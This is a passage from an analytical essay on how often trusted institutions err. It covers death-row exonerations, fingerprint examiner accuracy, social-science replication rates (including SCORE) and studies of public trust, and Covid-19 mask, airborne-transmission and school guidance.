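The first is that prisoners who left death row would have won exoneration as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this themselves. They expect fewer innocent people among the executed, because lawyers and judges look hardest as an execution approaches, and more among those who got life sentences, because judges and governors with doubts about guilt often reduce the sentence. They tested the effect with a second calculation, in which 2.2% of prisoners win exoneration within 21.4 years, 23.8% are executed and 48.3% get lesser sentences. If the executed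 had no chance of exoneration and those with lesser sentences had 1.77 times the average chance, the total is again 4.1%:

2.2% + (0 × 23.8%) + (1.77 × 2.2% × 48.3%) ≈ 4.1%

They consider a factor of 2 reasonable, which gives an estimate of 4.4%. Nobody has measured that factor, and a factor of 1 would lower the estimate to 3.3%, which is still more than 100 times Scalia's figure.

The second assumption is that exonerated people are innocent. If one in ten were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. The third is that every innocent person who stays on death row for 21.4 years is exonerated, which is surely too optimistic and makes the estimate too low. Gross and colleagues think this error outweighs the second, so they call 4.1% conservative. I agree that it is conservative, but by how much is a guess.

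In 2014 Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that the estimate implied more than 200 innocent people remained undiscovered. They were in addition to the 138 who had been exonerated, out of nearly 8,500 people sentenced to death since 1973. So even in the most closely examined cases in American law, the known errors were probably fewer than half of the total. Known death-row exonerations have since reached 200, according to Death Penalty Focus' *The number of death row exonerations in the U.S*.

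The 4.1% figure does not apply to other crimes or to hair cases. Police and prosecutors may pursue murders on weaker evidence than they would burglaries, which would make errors more common in murder cases, but there are no data to settle this.

### Testing fingerprint examiners

Researchers can avoid these inferences by testing examiners on evidence whose source is already known. Fingerprint examiners long resisted the idea that they had an error rate to measure. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, some claimed the method was infallible or had a "zero error rate" in experienced hands. After the FBI wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, an FBI committee recommended testing examiners.

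Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 did not. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing the non-matching pairs from difficult comparisons that came up in searches of an FBI database of 58 million people. The examiners accepted many missed matches to avoid false ones. They wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or about 0.15%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made that mistake at least once.

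No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 30% of their wrong exclusions. None repeated a false match, although only four of those cases were retested.

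There are good reasons not to apply the 0.15% figure directly to court cases. Most of the examiners were volunteers, and all knew they were being tested. However, a real laboratory would have had a second examiner check each identification, and the test did not. The chance that a declared match is right also depends on how many of the pairs really match. In the test, about two thirds did, and 99.8% of declared matches were right. Examiners identified roughly three fifths of the true pairs with usable prints. If they performed the same way when only one pair in 100 was a true match, as might happen when checking long lists of candidates from a database, about one declared match in five would be wrong.

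Critics also dispute how to count "inconclusive" answers. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" on every hard pair will make few errors, and including those answers in the denominator makes the error rate look lower. Kukucka raised this objection to a study of handwriting examiners. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to Kukucka* that they count such responses as neither right nor wrong and also report the rate Kukucka prefers. That is a fair defence, but a reader who sees only the headline rate will miss the difference between the two rates.

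Later results for prints are somewhat worse. A test of 226 examiners on palm prints found a false-match rate of 0.7% and a wrong-exclusion rate of 9.5%, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* adds that much of the published fingerprint research covers lifting prints, software and statistics, and so does little to establish how accurate examiners' own judgments are.

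### An audit before a verdict

After three exonerations prompted a review, the government identified nearly 3,000 cases in which FBI examiners might have given hair evidence. The three exonerations alone can't show how many wrong matches there were, because a wrong match came to light only if the hair or other evidence had survived, somebody paid for a DNA test and a court listened. If those three were the only errors in 3,000 cases, the rate was 0.1%. If only one wrong match in 100 came to light, there were about 300. If the 11% from Houck and Budowle's comparison held for all 3,000 cases, there were about 330.

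A small audit could have done so. Suppose a laboratory drew 100 of the old matches at random and ran DNA tests on the hairs. The audit would have a 90% chance of finding no errors if 0.1% of all the matches were wrong, but only about a 0.003% chance if 10% were wrong. An audit therefore makes sense as the first response to a few visible errors when there is too little evidence to judge the whole institution and a wrong judgment could do serious harm. Laypeople can be cautious before the results arrive. A juror in 2012 would have had good reason to want more evidence than a hair match before voting to convict.

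The FBI review had some features of a good audit. The reviewers defined an error before reading most of the transcripts, defence lawyers took part, and the four organisations agreed to release no results until they had reviewed a set number of cases, so nobody could stop when the results suited them. But the review checked only what the examiners had said, not whether their matches were correct. The FBI offered free DNA testing where a court ordered it or a prosecutor asked, so the tested cases were not a random sample, and the review produced no rate of wrong matches.

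The FBI's review is also hard for outsiders to check. The FBI has never published the transcripts, the names of the cases, or a full account of how reviewers classified statements. Because it had trained several hundred state and local examiners, it urged states to review their own laboratories' work. By 2023, Cole and colleagues had found some form of review in only 17 states, none of which had published its results. Texas gave them its data on 58 transcripts, the only state audit data that outside researchers have been able to use.

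## Failed replications in the social sciences

Social scientists have checked their own work more strictly than the FBI's reviewers, who read what hair examiners had told juries but did not retest the hairs. Several large teams have sampled published findings and rerun the studies, which gives an error rate with a known denominator.

A replication tests an earlier study's question with new evidence, either by repeating an experiment on new people or by analysing existing data that the original study did not use. Researchers usually count it as a success if the result is statistically significant and points the same way as the original. A result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Researchers often express the size of an effect as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

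### The 2015 project and its critics

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The replication teams judged 39 of the replications successful, the figure The New York Times (2026) uses. Effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

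*Psychology's replication crisis*, a teaching text, gives three possible reasons for a failed replication. The original result may have been a fluke, the replication may have missed a real effect, or the two studies may have differed too much to be comparable. Failed replications alone therefore don't show that two thirds of psychology is wrong.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2016 that the project's data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable. They complained that some replications differed greatly from the original designs, and noted that replications whose designs the original researchers had endorsed succeeded about four times as often as the others. Members of the project replied that this correlation could not show that bad designs had caused the failures. For example, researchers who privately doubted a finding might also have been reluctant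 to endorse a replication. They added that their data did not yet justify either an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion.

A later project, Many Labs 5, tested whether poor design explained the failed replications. Its researchers took ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors, had experts review improved designs, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories with much larger samples. The median correlation was 0.05 with the improved designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. At least for these ten studies, poor design was not the main reason for the failures.

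Other defenders say that psychological effects depend on context, so a study done in another country or decade may reasonably get a different result. There is some evidence for this. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, cite research in which findings on context-sensitive topics replicated less often, even after controlling for sample size and effect size. But an effect that disappears when the setting changes is narrower than most articles suggest, and a layperson who reads about it in a newspaper has no way of knowing which settings it applies to.

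### What SCORE found

The largest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding in 2019. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the project's 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing.

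In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance, and the teams used the original materials where they could get them. The replications succeeded for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper is given equal weight. The figures differ because the teams tested several claims from some papers. In the second figure, a paper with four successes out of five counts as 0.8 of a success.

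Replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of papers and a significant result that contradicted the original for 9.7%. Chance alone should produce a significant result in the wrong direction at most about 2.5% of the time, so some of these contradictions probably come from real differences between settings or from a flaw in one of the two studies.

Among claims whose effects could be put on a common scale, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for 1%. Many of the effects that replicated were therefore much less useful than readers of the original papers would have thought.

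No field did clearly better than the rest. Education had the highest replication rate (63.1%, 13 papers) and economics the lowest (42.5%, 24 papers), but with so few papers, differences of this size could easily be chance. Psychology, the field with the worst reputation, was in the middle at 49.0%.

Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues worry that people who run replications "cherry-pick" findings they already doubt, which would inflate the failure rate. SCORE limited this risk by drawing papers at random, but did not eliminate it. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Which papers they replicated depended mostly on what they could afford and who was available. Studies that were expensive to repeat are probably underrepresented, and nobody knows whether those are more or less reliable.

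Other SCORE teams looked for errors without collecting new data. They could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. When they repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, 74% gave at least approximately the published result and 54% gave it precisely. The share that matched at least approximately was 91% when the team had the original data and code, and 38% when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, though some of those failures may have been the team's own mistakes. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose their own reasonable way of analysing the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. A layperson can easily see whether a paper shared its data, and withholding data without a good reason is closer to negligence than failing a replication is.

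### How the rate depends on the definition of failure

Tyner and colleagues scored their replications in thirteen ways. The share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Four of the definitions show why the range is so wide:

| A replication succeeds if | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| the original and new results, combined, show an effect | 74.8% |
| the new result is significant and has the same pattern | 49.3% |
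| the new estimate lies within the original's margin of error | 38.6% |
| the original estimate lies within the new study's margin of error | 28.6% |

The same replication can pass some of these tests and fail others. The median original study had a sample of 206 and a correlation of 0.25, and the median replication had a sample of 545 and a correlation of 0.10. For two studies with exactly those numbers, the replication is significant, so it succeeds by the usual test. Combining the two gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is also significant. But the replication fails by the last two definitions, because the original's margin of error (0.12 to 0.37) excludes 0.10 and the replication's (0.02 to 0.18) excludes 0.25.

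The combined test is the most lenient because it counts the original result as evidence for itself. That is fair only if journals publish studies regardless of their results, and they mostly don't. The strictest test can be too harsh because a larger replication has a narrower margin of error, which makes it more likely to exclude the original estimate even when the two differ only slightly.

The right definition depends on the question being asked. A psychologist testing a theory may care only whether an effect exists. A school deciding whether to pay for a new teaching method needs to know how large the effect is, so the lower figures in the table are more relevant to it. A critic who cites 28.6% and a defender who cites 74.8% can both be quoting SCORE correctly.

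### Why repeating only positive results lowers the rate

SCORE's teams tried to replicate only claims that an effect exists. Some of those claims reached significance partly by luck, which does not carry over to the next study, so their effects tend to shrink on replication (regression to the mean).

If a true correlation is 0.14 and 200 teams each test it on 200 people, about half will get a significant result. The significant results will average about 0.20, and the others about 0.08. If journals publish only the significant results and someone repeats those studies at the same size, about half of the replications will fail, even though every published study was right that the correlation exists. Repeating all 200 studies would show no decline in the average correlation, because the original overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

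Authors and journals seem to have done most of this selection before SCORE began, as they did with the antidepressant trials. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all reported claims were significant, so excluding the rest removed only about a tenth.

The SCORE replications were much larger than the original studies, and their median chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one was 99.6%. The larger samples help less than this figure suggests, because the chance of detecting the true effect was lower if the original study overestimated it. A sample of 545 will almost always detect a correlation of 0.25, but will detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

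The estimated share of false claims depends on how often replications detect real effects. Suppose a false claim passes replication 2.5% of the time. If replications detect 90% of real effects, a success rate of 49.3% implies that about 54% of the claims were real, and a claim that failed its replication still has an 11% chance of being real. If they detect only 65%, the same success rate implies that about 75% were real, and a claim that failed has a 52% chance of being real, so one failure is weak evidence that it is false. "Real" here means only that there is some effect in the stated direction, which may be too small to matter.

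### Single papers and textbook conclusions

The SCORE rate applies to individual claims in individual papers, mostly as first reported. A well-founded textbook conclusion rests on many studies by different people. On either of the assumptions above, a claim that passes one independent replication is about 98% likely to be real. So someone can consistently give a newly published finding even odds and be confident in one that several teams have confirmed.

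This comfort is limited because some textbook claims rest on one famous experiment. Others rest on many published studies, which may agree partly because journals did not publish the ones that disagreed. Tyner and colleagues also point out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure, in which case the result will keep recurring even though the interpretation is wrong. SCORE did not measure how often textbook conclusions fail, so its rate should not be used to attack or defend them.

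The rate is also a few years out of date. Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data since 2018, and more researchers now register their plans before collecting data. The Center for Open Science thinks these changes may have helped, but it is too early to tell. Within the years SCORE covered, later papers did not do significantly better than earlier ones.

### Predicting which claims would hold

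SCORE also asked people to predict the results. Groups of experts discussed each claim and then gave their estimates, and participants in a market bet on the outcomes. By the best-performing measure for each method, the predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, compared with about half the time for guessing. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier project on 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, in which the correlation between researchers' average prediction and the outcome was 0.76.

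Researchers have some idea which published findings are weak, but journals do not pass this knowledge on. If experts' predictions are equally accurate for claims that replicate and claims that don't, a claim they expect to replicate has about a 77% chance of doing so, and one they doubt has about a 23% chance. For a layperson, an independent researcher's opinion of a paper is considerably better evidence than a journal's decision to accept it.

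Three automated methods did worse, and none was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that the machines were picking up "some kind of signal" but were not accurate enough to use alone. SCORE's teams designed these systems for a program that began in 2019, so their results tell us little about what the AI models of late 2026 could do.

### How people react to a low replication rate

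Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, first asked 271 American online workers to guess how many of the 100 studies in the 2015 project had replicated. The average guess was 61. People who guessed higher also trusted psychologists more.

In four further experiments, with about 90 to 100 people in each group, participants were told the result and then rated their trust in psychologists from 1 to 7. One item was whether they trusted the community "to do what is right". Some groups heard made-up results, and others heard about reforms or reasons for the failures.

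| What the experiment varied | Trust when told only that 39 of 100 replicated | Trust in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| The replication rate | 4.63 | 61 replicated: 4.94; 83 replicated: 5.26 |
| News of reforms | 4.66 | 39 replicated, but research is now more open: 4.80; 83 replicated: 5.27 |
| The explanation | 4.76 | hidden differences between studies: 4.80; bad research practices: 4.45 |
| Later improvement | 4.35 | still only 41 after reforms: 4.32; now 83 after reforms: 4.54 |

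In both experiments that compared the two figures, trust was about half a standard deviation lower among people who heard 39 than among those who heard 83. None of the attempts to repair trust made a significant difference compared with hearing 39 alone, but Wingen and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small to rule out modest benefits.

Anvari and Lakens (2018) got a similar result in a study of 1,129 people. Reading about replication failures lowered people's trust in past psychological research. Also telling them about reforms did not restore that trust, and it lowered their trust in future research. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, discuss the possibility that this happened because readers were surprised to learn that scientists were not already working this way. If so, their reaction was reasonable, because announcing a reform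 also reveals that something needed reforming.

In a later German experiment, all 390 participants watched an animated video about the replication crisis and its causes, and half saw an extra three and a half minutes about reforms. Those who saw the extra part trusted researchers slightly more (5.2 against 5.0 on a 7-point scale) and current findings more (5.3 against 5.0), but older findings less (3.7 against 4.4). If the reforms work, the evidence would support distinguishing between old and new research in this way. However, the longer video also differed in tone, and participants answered immediately after watching it.

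### Admitting doubt

Altenmüller and colleagues tested reactions to individual scientists in two experiments with 702 participants. In the first, people read an invented interview with a psychologist who either doubted one of his own earlier findings or said that the study had no weaknesses. He also said whether he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data. Readers rated the self-critical psychologist higher on integrity and goodwill, and no lower on expertise. Promising reforms had a much larger effect. On a 6-point scale, readers rated the credibility of his future work at about 2.9 on average when he refused reforms and about 4.2 when he promised some or many.

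The second experiment added a version in which the scientist did not mention doubt. His credibility was 4.28 when he expressed doubt, 4.24 when he did not mention it and 3.63 when he called his results definite. Denying doubt therefore lowered trust, but admitting it did not raise trust above the neutral level. The result is modest because he volunteered his doubt before anyone had shown him to be wrong.

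It is worse for researchers when someone else finds the problem. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues gave people a news story in which another team either confirmed or failed to confirm a psychologist's finding. Readers rated the psychologist as much less competent, likable and honest when the replication failed, and this was equally true for men and women.

Scientists seldom say publicly that they doubt their own findings. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) publicly invited psychologists to say which of their findings they no longer believed because of their own mistakes. They received statements on six studies in about seven months, and on seven more later. In one, Christopher Chabris wrote that he and his coauthor on a 1992 experiment with chess masters had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and kept one that suited their hypothesis. An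 anonymous survey suggested that many other researchers had lost confidence in one of their findings without saying so in public. Public self-corrections are therefore a poor guide to how many of their own findings researchers doubt.

### Whether the loss of trust was proportionate

People expected 61 studies to replicate, so they were right to trust psychologists less after learning that only 39 had. Good and bad news changed trust by about the same amount. Compared with the group told 61, trust was 0.31 points lower among those told 39 and 0.32 points higher among those told 83. If trust is easier to lose than to gain, as Slovic claims, the bad news should have had a larger effect, though with groups this small the study could have missed a difference.

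It is harder to say whether trust fell by the right amount, because no formula converts a replication rate into points on a trust scale. People who heard the lowest rate still rated their trust above the midpoint of 4. A replication rate is strong evidence about whether to believe the next finding but weaker evidence about whether psychologists are honest, and the questions were mainly about honesty. A drop of half a standard deviation in that kind of trust, when the reported failure rate rises from 17% to 61%, does not look like an overreaction.

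Trust seems to respond less proportionately to recovery. People who heard that the rate had risen to 83% trusted psychologists only 0.22 points more than people who heard that it had stayed near 40%. The difference could be due to chance, and one good year might reasonably not erase a bad record. But the difference was about a third of the gap between people who heard only the 39% figure and people who heard only the 83% figure.

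Reactions to individual researchers whose findings fail to replicate seem clearly excessive. Suppose a careful psychologist's findings replicate 60% of the time and a careless one's 40%. One failed replication then multiplies the odds that a psychologist is careless by only 1.5, and it is almost no evidence about whether the psychologist is likable.

### What the experiments leave open

All of these experiments measured what people said within minutes of reading or watching something. None showed whether the effect lasted, or whether anyone then ignored good advice. Participants were also not asked whom they would believe instead.

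Few people outside experiments have heard about the failed replications. Only 11 of Wingen's first 271 participants knew of the 2015 project. Mede and colleagues, in *The "Replication Crisis" in the Public Eye* (2021), found that most people in a representative German survey were unaware of the crisis. Most saw replication as a sign that science checks itself, though supporters of the right-wing party AfD were more inclined to see a reason to distrust science. Experiments that tell every participant about the failures therefore show how much the news could affect trust, but its actual effect so far may be much smaller.

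The samples were narrow as well. In Altenmüller's second experiment, 81% of the participants were women and 90% had attended or were attending university. In the first, the researchers dropped 184 of the 521 people who finished, 105 of them for misremembering what the scientist had said. Excluding those 105 is sensible for testing whether a message works on people who take it in, but many newspaper readers don't take in what they read.

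These studies are also psychology experiments, a type of study that SCORE's teams could replicate about half the time, with smaller effects when they did. The finding that trust drops after people hear about a low replication rate is among the safer results, since Wingen and colleagues found it twice and Anvari and Lakens independently found something similar. The evidence that reforms fail to restore trust is weaker, because it comes from small groups reading short texts, and the results from the longer German video point the other way.

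## Public health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic

SCORE's researchers could calculate a failure rate because they drew their claims from a known set of papers. Nobody has such a set for what health agencies said during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agencies put out guidelines, death counts, videos, tweets and answers to reporters, and no one has settled which of these to count. People also disagree about how many errors there were, because much of this was advice, which combines facts with a judgement about which harms are worse. A parent who thinks a lost school year is worse than some extra infections, and a teacher who thinks the opposite, can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether keeping schools closed was a mistake.

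The word "error" also covers several things here. Officials may have made a reasonable judgement that later evidence overturned, held on to a position after the evidence turned against it, or presented a guess as a fact. They may also have chosen a statement for its effect on people's behaviour, which makes it tactical whether or not it is true.

### Masks, February to April 2020

On 17 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told the editors of USA Today that drugstore masks leaked too much to protect people much. He said Americans had "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". Later that month the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, asked people on Twitter to stop buying masks, which he called "NOT effective" for the general public, because health workers needed them. On 3 April, 46 days after Fauci's interview, the Centers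 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, reversed this advice and recommended cloth face coverings (Kertscher, *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public*).

The original recommendation was reasonable. Officials believed that people without symptoms seldom spread the virus, and if that had been true, masks on healthy shoppers would have done little. Critics still quote Adams's tweet as a contradiction because it implies that masks protect nurses but nobody else. But Lichtenstein (2022), in *Inconvenient Truth and Inductive Risk in Covid-19 Science*, points out that masks could well be far more useful beside a coughing patient than in a shop. When evidence of spread without symptoms grew in March, the CDC changed its advice fairly quickly.

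The officials' certainty was much harder to defend. Few trials had tested masks outside hospitals, and most of those concerned influenza, so officials could have said that they had no good evidence either way. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, write that health agencies commonly mistake missing evidence for evidence of no effect. By July, according to Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020), studies suggested that masks could greatly reduce the risk of infection. But a 2023 Cochrane review of medical trials found that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief responded to the publicity by saying that the trials had mostly tested programs to promote masks and could not show whether masks themselves work. Nearly seven years later, it is still unclear how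 wrong the February advice was.

The suspicion that the advice was tactical comes from the officials' own explanations. Fauci said a few months later that masks had been in very short supply and officials had feared a rush to buy them would leave health workers without any. Asked in July whether the shortage was the reason, Adams cited the earlier science on spread by people without symptoms and added that hoarding "was a part of it". Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, states as fact in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* (2022) that Fauci told a lie and later admitted it, and that public trust fell as a result.

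Some evidence suggests that Fauci did not lie when he advised the public against wearing masks. *The noble lies of COVID-19*, an article reposted by The Trumpet, reports that he gave the same advice in private emails. An opinion writer in the Washington Examiner, who suspected a noble lie in the spring of 2020, conceded that Fauci had explained his doubts about masks in detail. Fauci probably believed that masks did little for the public and also wanted to save them for hospitals. If so, the shortage led him to advise against masks more firmly than his evidence justified, and he later overstated its role in his advice.

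A clearer example is Fauci's statements about the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic dies out. Econlib's *Signal Extraction Problems in Public Health* quotes his December 2020 explanation of why his estimate had risen. He had been saying 70% to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed more willingness, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80% or 85%. He also said that nobody knew the true figure and that it was probably between 70% and 90%, so he never gave a number he thought impossible. But the polls, which contain no information about the virus, influenced which number he gave.

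### Why a tactical statement should cost more trust than a mistake

Suppose an honest health office studies whether a measure works and gets the right answer 90% of the time. If it announces that the measure does little, a listener who initially thought both answers equally likely should become 90% sure of it. Now suppose that half the time the office makes this announcement regardless of its findings, to discourage people from using the measure. It will then make the announcement in 95% of cases where the measure does little and 55% of cases where it works. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7, and the listener should be only 63% sure. An honest office would have to be wrong 37% of the time for its announcement to be equally weak evidence.

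As studies accumulate, a health office learns more and makes fewer honest mistakes. A tactical office learns just as much but doesn't always pass it on, and listeners cannot tell when it is holding back. But if the office announces, against its own wishes, that the measure works, the likelihood ratio is still 9. Someone who suspects tactics should therefore give less weight to claims that suit an agency's aims, but full weight to unwelcome ones.

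One possible defence of the mask advice relies on a principle many philosophers accept: how sure a scientist must be before making a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A drug company needs more evidence that its drug has no lethal side effects than a belt maker needs that its buckles won't break. Recommending masks by mistake could have left hospitals without their supply, so perhaps officials were right to demand more evidence first. Lichtenstein replies that hospitals would have lost the masks even if the recommendation was correct, because people believing it would have caused the shortage. The risk of a shortage therefore gave no reason to demand more evidence. Experts who demand more evidence for inconvenient claims are behaving as everyone else does. Lichtenstein thinks society could accept this, but would then have less reason to give them political power on the basis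 of their expertise.

In *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, Director (2023) argues that officials may lie only if they have well-founded confidence that the threatened harm is very serious, the lie would prevent it, the net benefit would be large, and no honest method would work nearly as well. Director argues that if officials did lie about masks, they failed this test, because they could have told the truth, asked people to make cloth masks, and restricted sales to medical buyers until supplies recovered. Director's evidence that lies reduce compliance comes largely from surveys in which people who trust agencies also tend to follow their advice. Such surveys cannot show that lying reduces trust or compliance.

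The philosopher Stephen John defends some concealment. If the public has a false picture of how science works, he argues, showing people how it really works may lower their trust without improving their understanding. He imagines a skilled diagnostician who consults databases while her patient believes she relies on intuition. Director answers that such deceptions are fragile and greatly reduce trust when people discover them. John's doctor also hides only her method and still gives a correct diagnosis, whereas a tactical statement can change the conclusion people act on.

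### The denial that the virus was airborne

In its first public advice, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to travel much more than a metre. Many scientists who study the physics of air thought that people were also inhaling it in aerosols, particles small enough to float. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, and Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace how the official position changed:

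| Date | Official position |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2020 | WHO's director-general calls the virus airborne at a press conference, then says he misused a "military word" and meant droplets |
| 28 March 2020 | WHO tweets "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" as a fact check and treats the contrary claim as misinformation |
| 9 July 2020 | Three days after 238 scientists publish a letter arguing for airborne spread, WHO answers that nobody has demonstrated it outside certain medical procedures |
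| September 2020 | The CDC posts a page accepting airborne spread and removes it three days later |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO accepts that aerosols are important, without using the word "airborne" |
| 7 May 2021 | The CDC accepts that inhaling aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | WHO states on one web page that the virus is airborne at short and long range |

In February 2020 the droplet view was reasonable, because most infection specialists had learned it. The March tweet overstated the evidence for it, because nobody had ruled out airborne spread and several scientists were already calling it likely. Japan's government showed that caution was possible by making no firm claim about how the virus spread and acting early on the assumption that it might be airborne.

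By July 2020, WHO was failing to update its position. Its scientists relied partly on the faulty inference that droplets must be responsible because most people caught the virus at close range. Aerosols are also densest near the person breathing them out, much like cigarette smoke, so both theories predict infections at close range. WHO's advisers also assumed that only particles under five microns could float, though particles of up to 100 microns can travel some way. The expert group behind the advice consisted mostly of hospital infection specialists, and a review that WHO commissioned in 2021 had no aerosol scientist among its authors.

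Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake back more than a century. Doctors once blamed foul air for diseases that spread through water or by touch. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin helped persuade the profession that infection through the air was very unlikely, and for about fifty years doctors did not consider any major respiratory disease mainly airborne. The doctors had overcorrected, as did the intelligence analysts who had underestimated Iraq in 1990, and both groups kept their new belief after the evidence stopped supporting it.

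It is harder to say whether WHO's statements were tactical. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that the droplet theory was convenient because it made the shortage of protective equipment less urgent and let agencies give simple advice about washing hands and keeping a distance. They suggest that policymakers seized on it unconsciously, and they present no document in which a WHO official privately doubted it. WHO's later avoidance of the word "airborne" looks more deliberate. Around April 2021, a senior WHO official told an interviewer that WHO was promoting ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but avoided using that word.

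Both histories come from participants in the dispute. Trisha Greenhalgh is an author of both, and several of her co-authors on the second were prominent in the campaign to change WHO's position. Still, Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist at the time, reached much the same conclusion when she left in 2022. "We should have done it much earlier, based on the available evidence," she said in an interview reported in The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made*.

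In June 2020, Quebec health officials who followed the droplet theory forbade most health workers to wear N95 masks, which filter aerosols. The nurses' union challenged the ban at a labour tribunal and won in March 2021. The union said there was no shortage of these masks, and the province's health minister later confirmed that supplies were sufficient, so a shortage can't explain why the officials kept fighting the case. By the time the minister confirmed this, more than 17,000 health workers had caught the virus, though it is unknown how many of them would have been protected by better masks.

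### Reopening American schools

All American public schools had closed by 25 March 2020. Closing them was a reasonable precaution, since children spread influenza readily and nobody yet knew how much they spread the new virus. According to Education Next's *The Junk Science of Pandemic School Closure*, the journalist David Zweig disputes this in a book, arguing that scientists already knew that coronaviruses usually made children less ill than adults and that children were less likely to spread them. That evidence was a reason to review the closures within weeks, but a weak reason to keep schools open during the first wave.

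By January 2021 there was much more evidence. Researchers in Norway and North Carolina had reported little spread in schools. The CDC's journal published a study of 17 schools in Wood County, Wisconsin, with 5,530 pupils and staff. The study found very little transmission between pupils and none to teachers during an autumn when the virus was common locally.

On 12 February 2021 the CDC published guidance that tied school reopening to local levels of virus transmission. Where transmission was high, it recommended that secondary schools without regular testing teach remotely, and that younger children attend part-time and sit six feet apart. Tracy Beth Høeg, the senior author of the Wisconsin study, told Congress that more than 90% of the country then counted as having high transmission (Høeg 2023, *Congressional Testimony by Tracy Beth Høeg, MD, PhD*). She also testified that the schools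 in her study had no testing program, that more than 90% of the younger pupils sat less than six feet apart, and that the CDC never asked her or her co-authors about any of this.

The guidance was partly defensible. A more contagious variant was spreading, most teachers were unvaccinated, and the Wisconsin schools were rural and mask-wearing there was common. The CDC also advised that schools should be the last places to close and the first to reopen. But it presented the six-foot rule with more confidence than anyone could justify. Fauci told congressional investigators in 2024 that the rule "sort of just appeared", and later explained that he meant no trial had compared different distances. After a study found no clear difference between three feet and six, the CDC changed the distance to three feet for most classrooms on 19 March, five weeks after the guidance came out. This correction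 was faster than the one in the airborne dispute, but it came late in the school year.

The lasting complaint about the CDC's school guidance concerns the influence of teachers' unions. The agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, exchanged text messages with the leaders of the two largest unions up to the day before publication. According to press reports in 2021, the CDC adopted two suggestions from one union almost word for word. One said that a new variant might require new guidance, and the other concerned remote work for teachers at high medical risk. Neither was a false claim about the virus, and teachers know useful things about how schools run. The fault was that readers took the guidance to be the agency's independent scientific judgement when an interested party had helped write it.

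No measurement could settle whether the guidance as a whole was wrong, because the answer depended on how people weighed the harms of each choice. People weighed those harms differently when deciding whether to open a school at a given level of risk. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a tornado warning must also weigh the harms of each choice.

### The list of 25 numerical errors

Wrong numbers are easier to judge than advice. *Statistical and Numerical Errors Made by the US Centers for Disease Control* (Krohnert, Haslam and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 numerical errors and was written by four critics of the agency. Kelley Krohnert, a technical writer from Georgia, had been finding mistakes in Covid data for years. The others were Tracy Beth Høeg and two colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, Alyson Haslam and Vinay Prasad. Høeg and Prasad took senior posts at the Food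 and Drug Administration in 2025.

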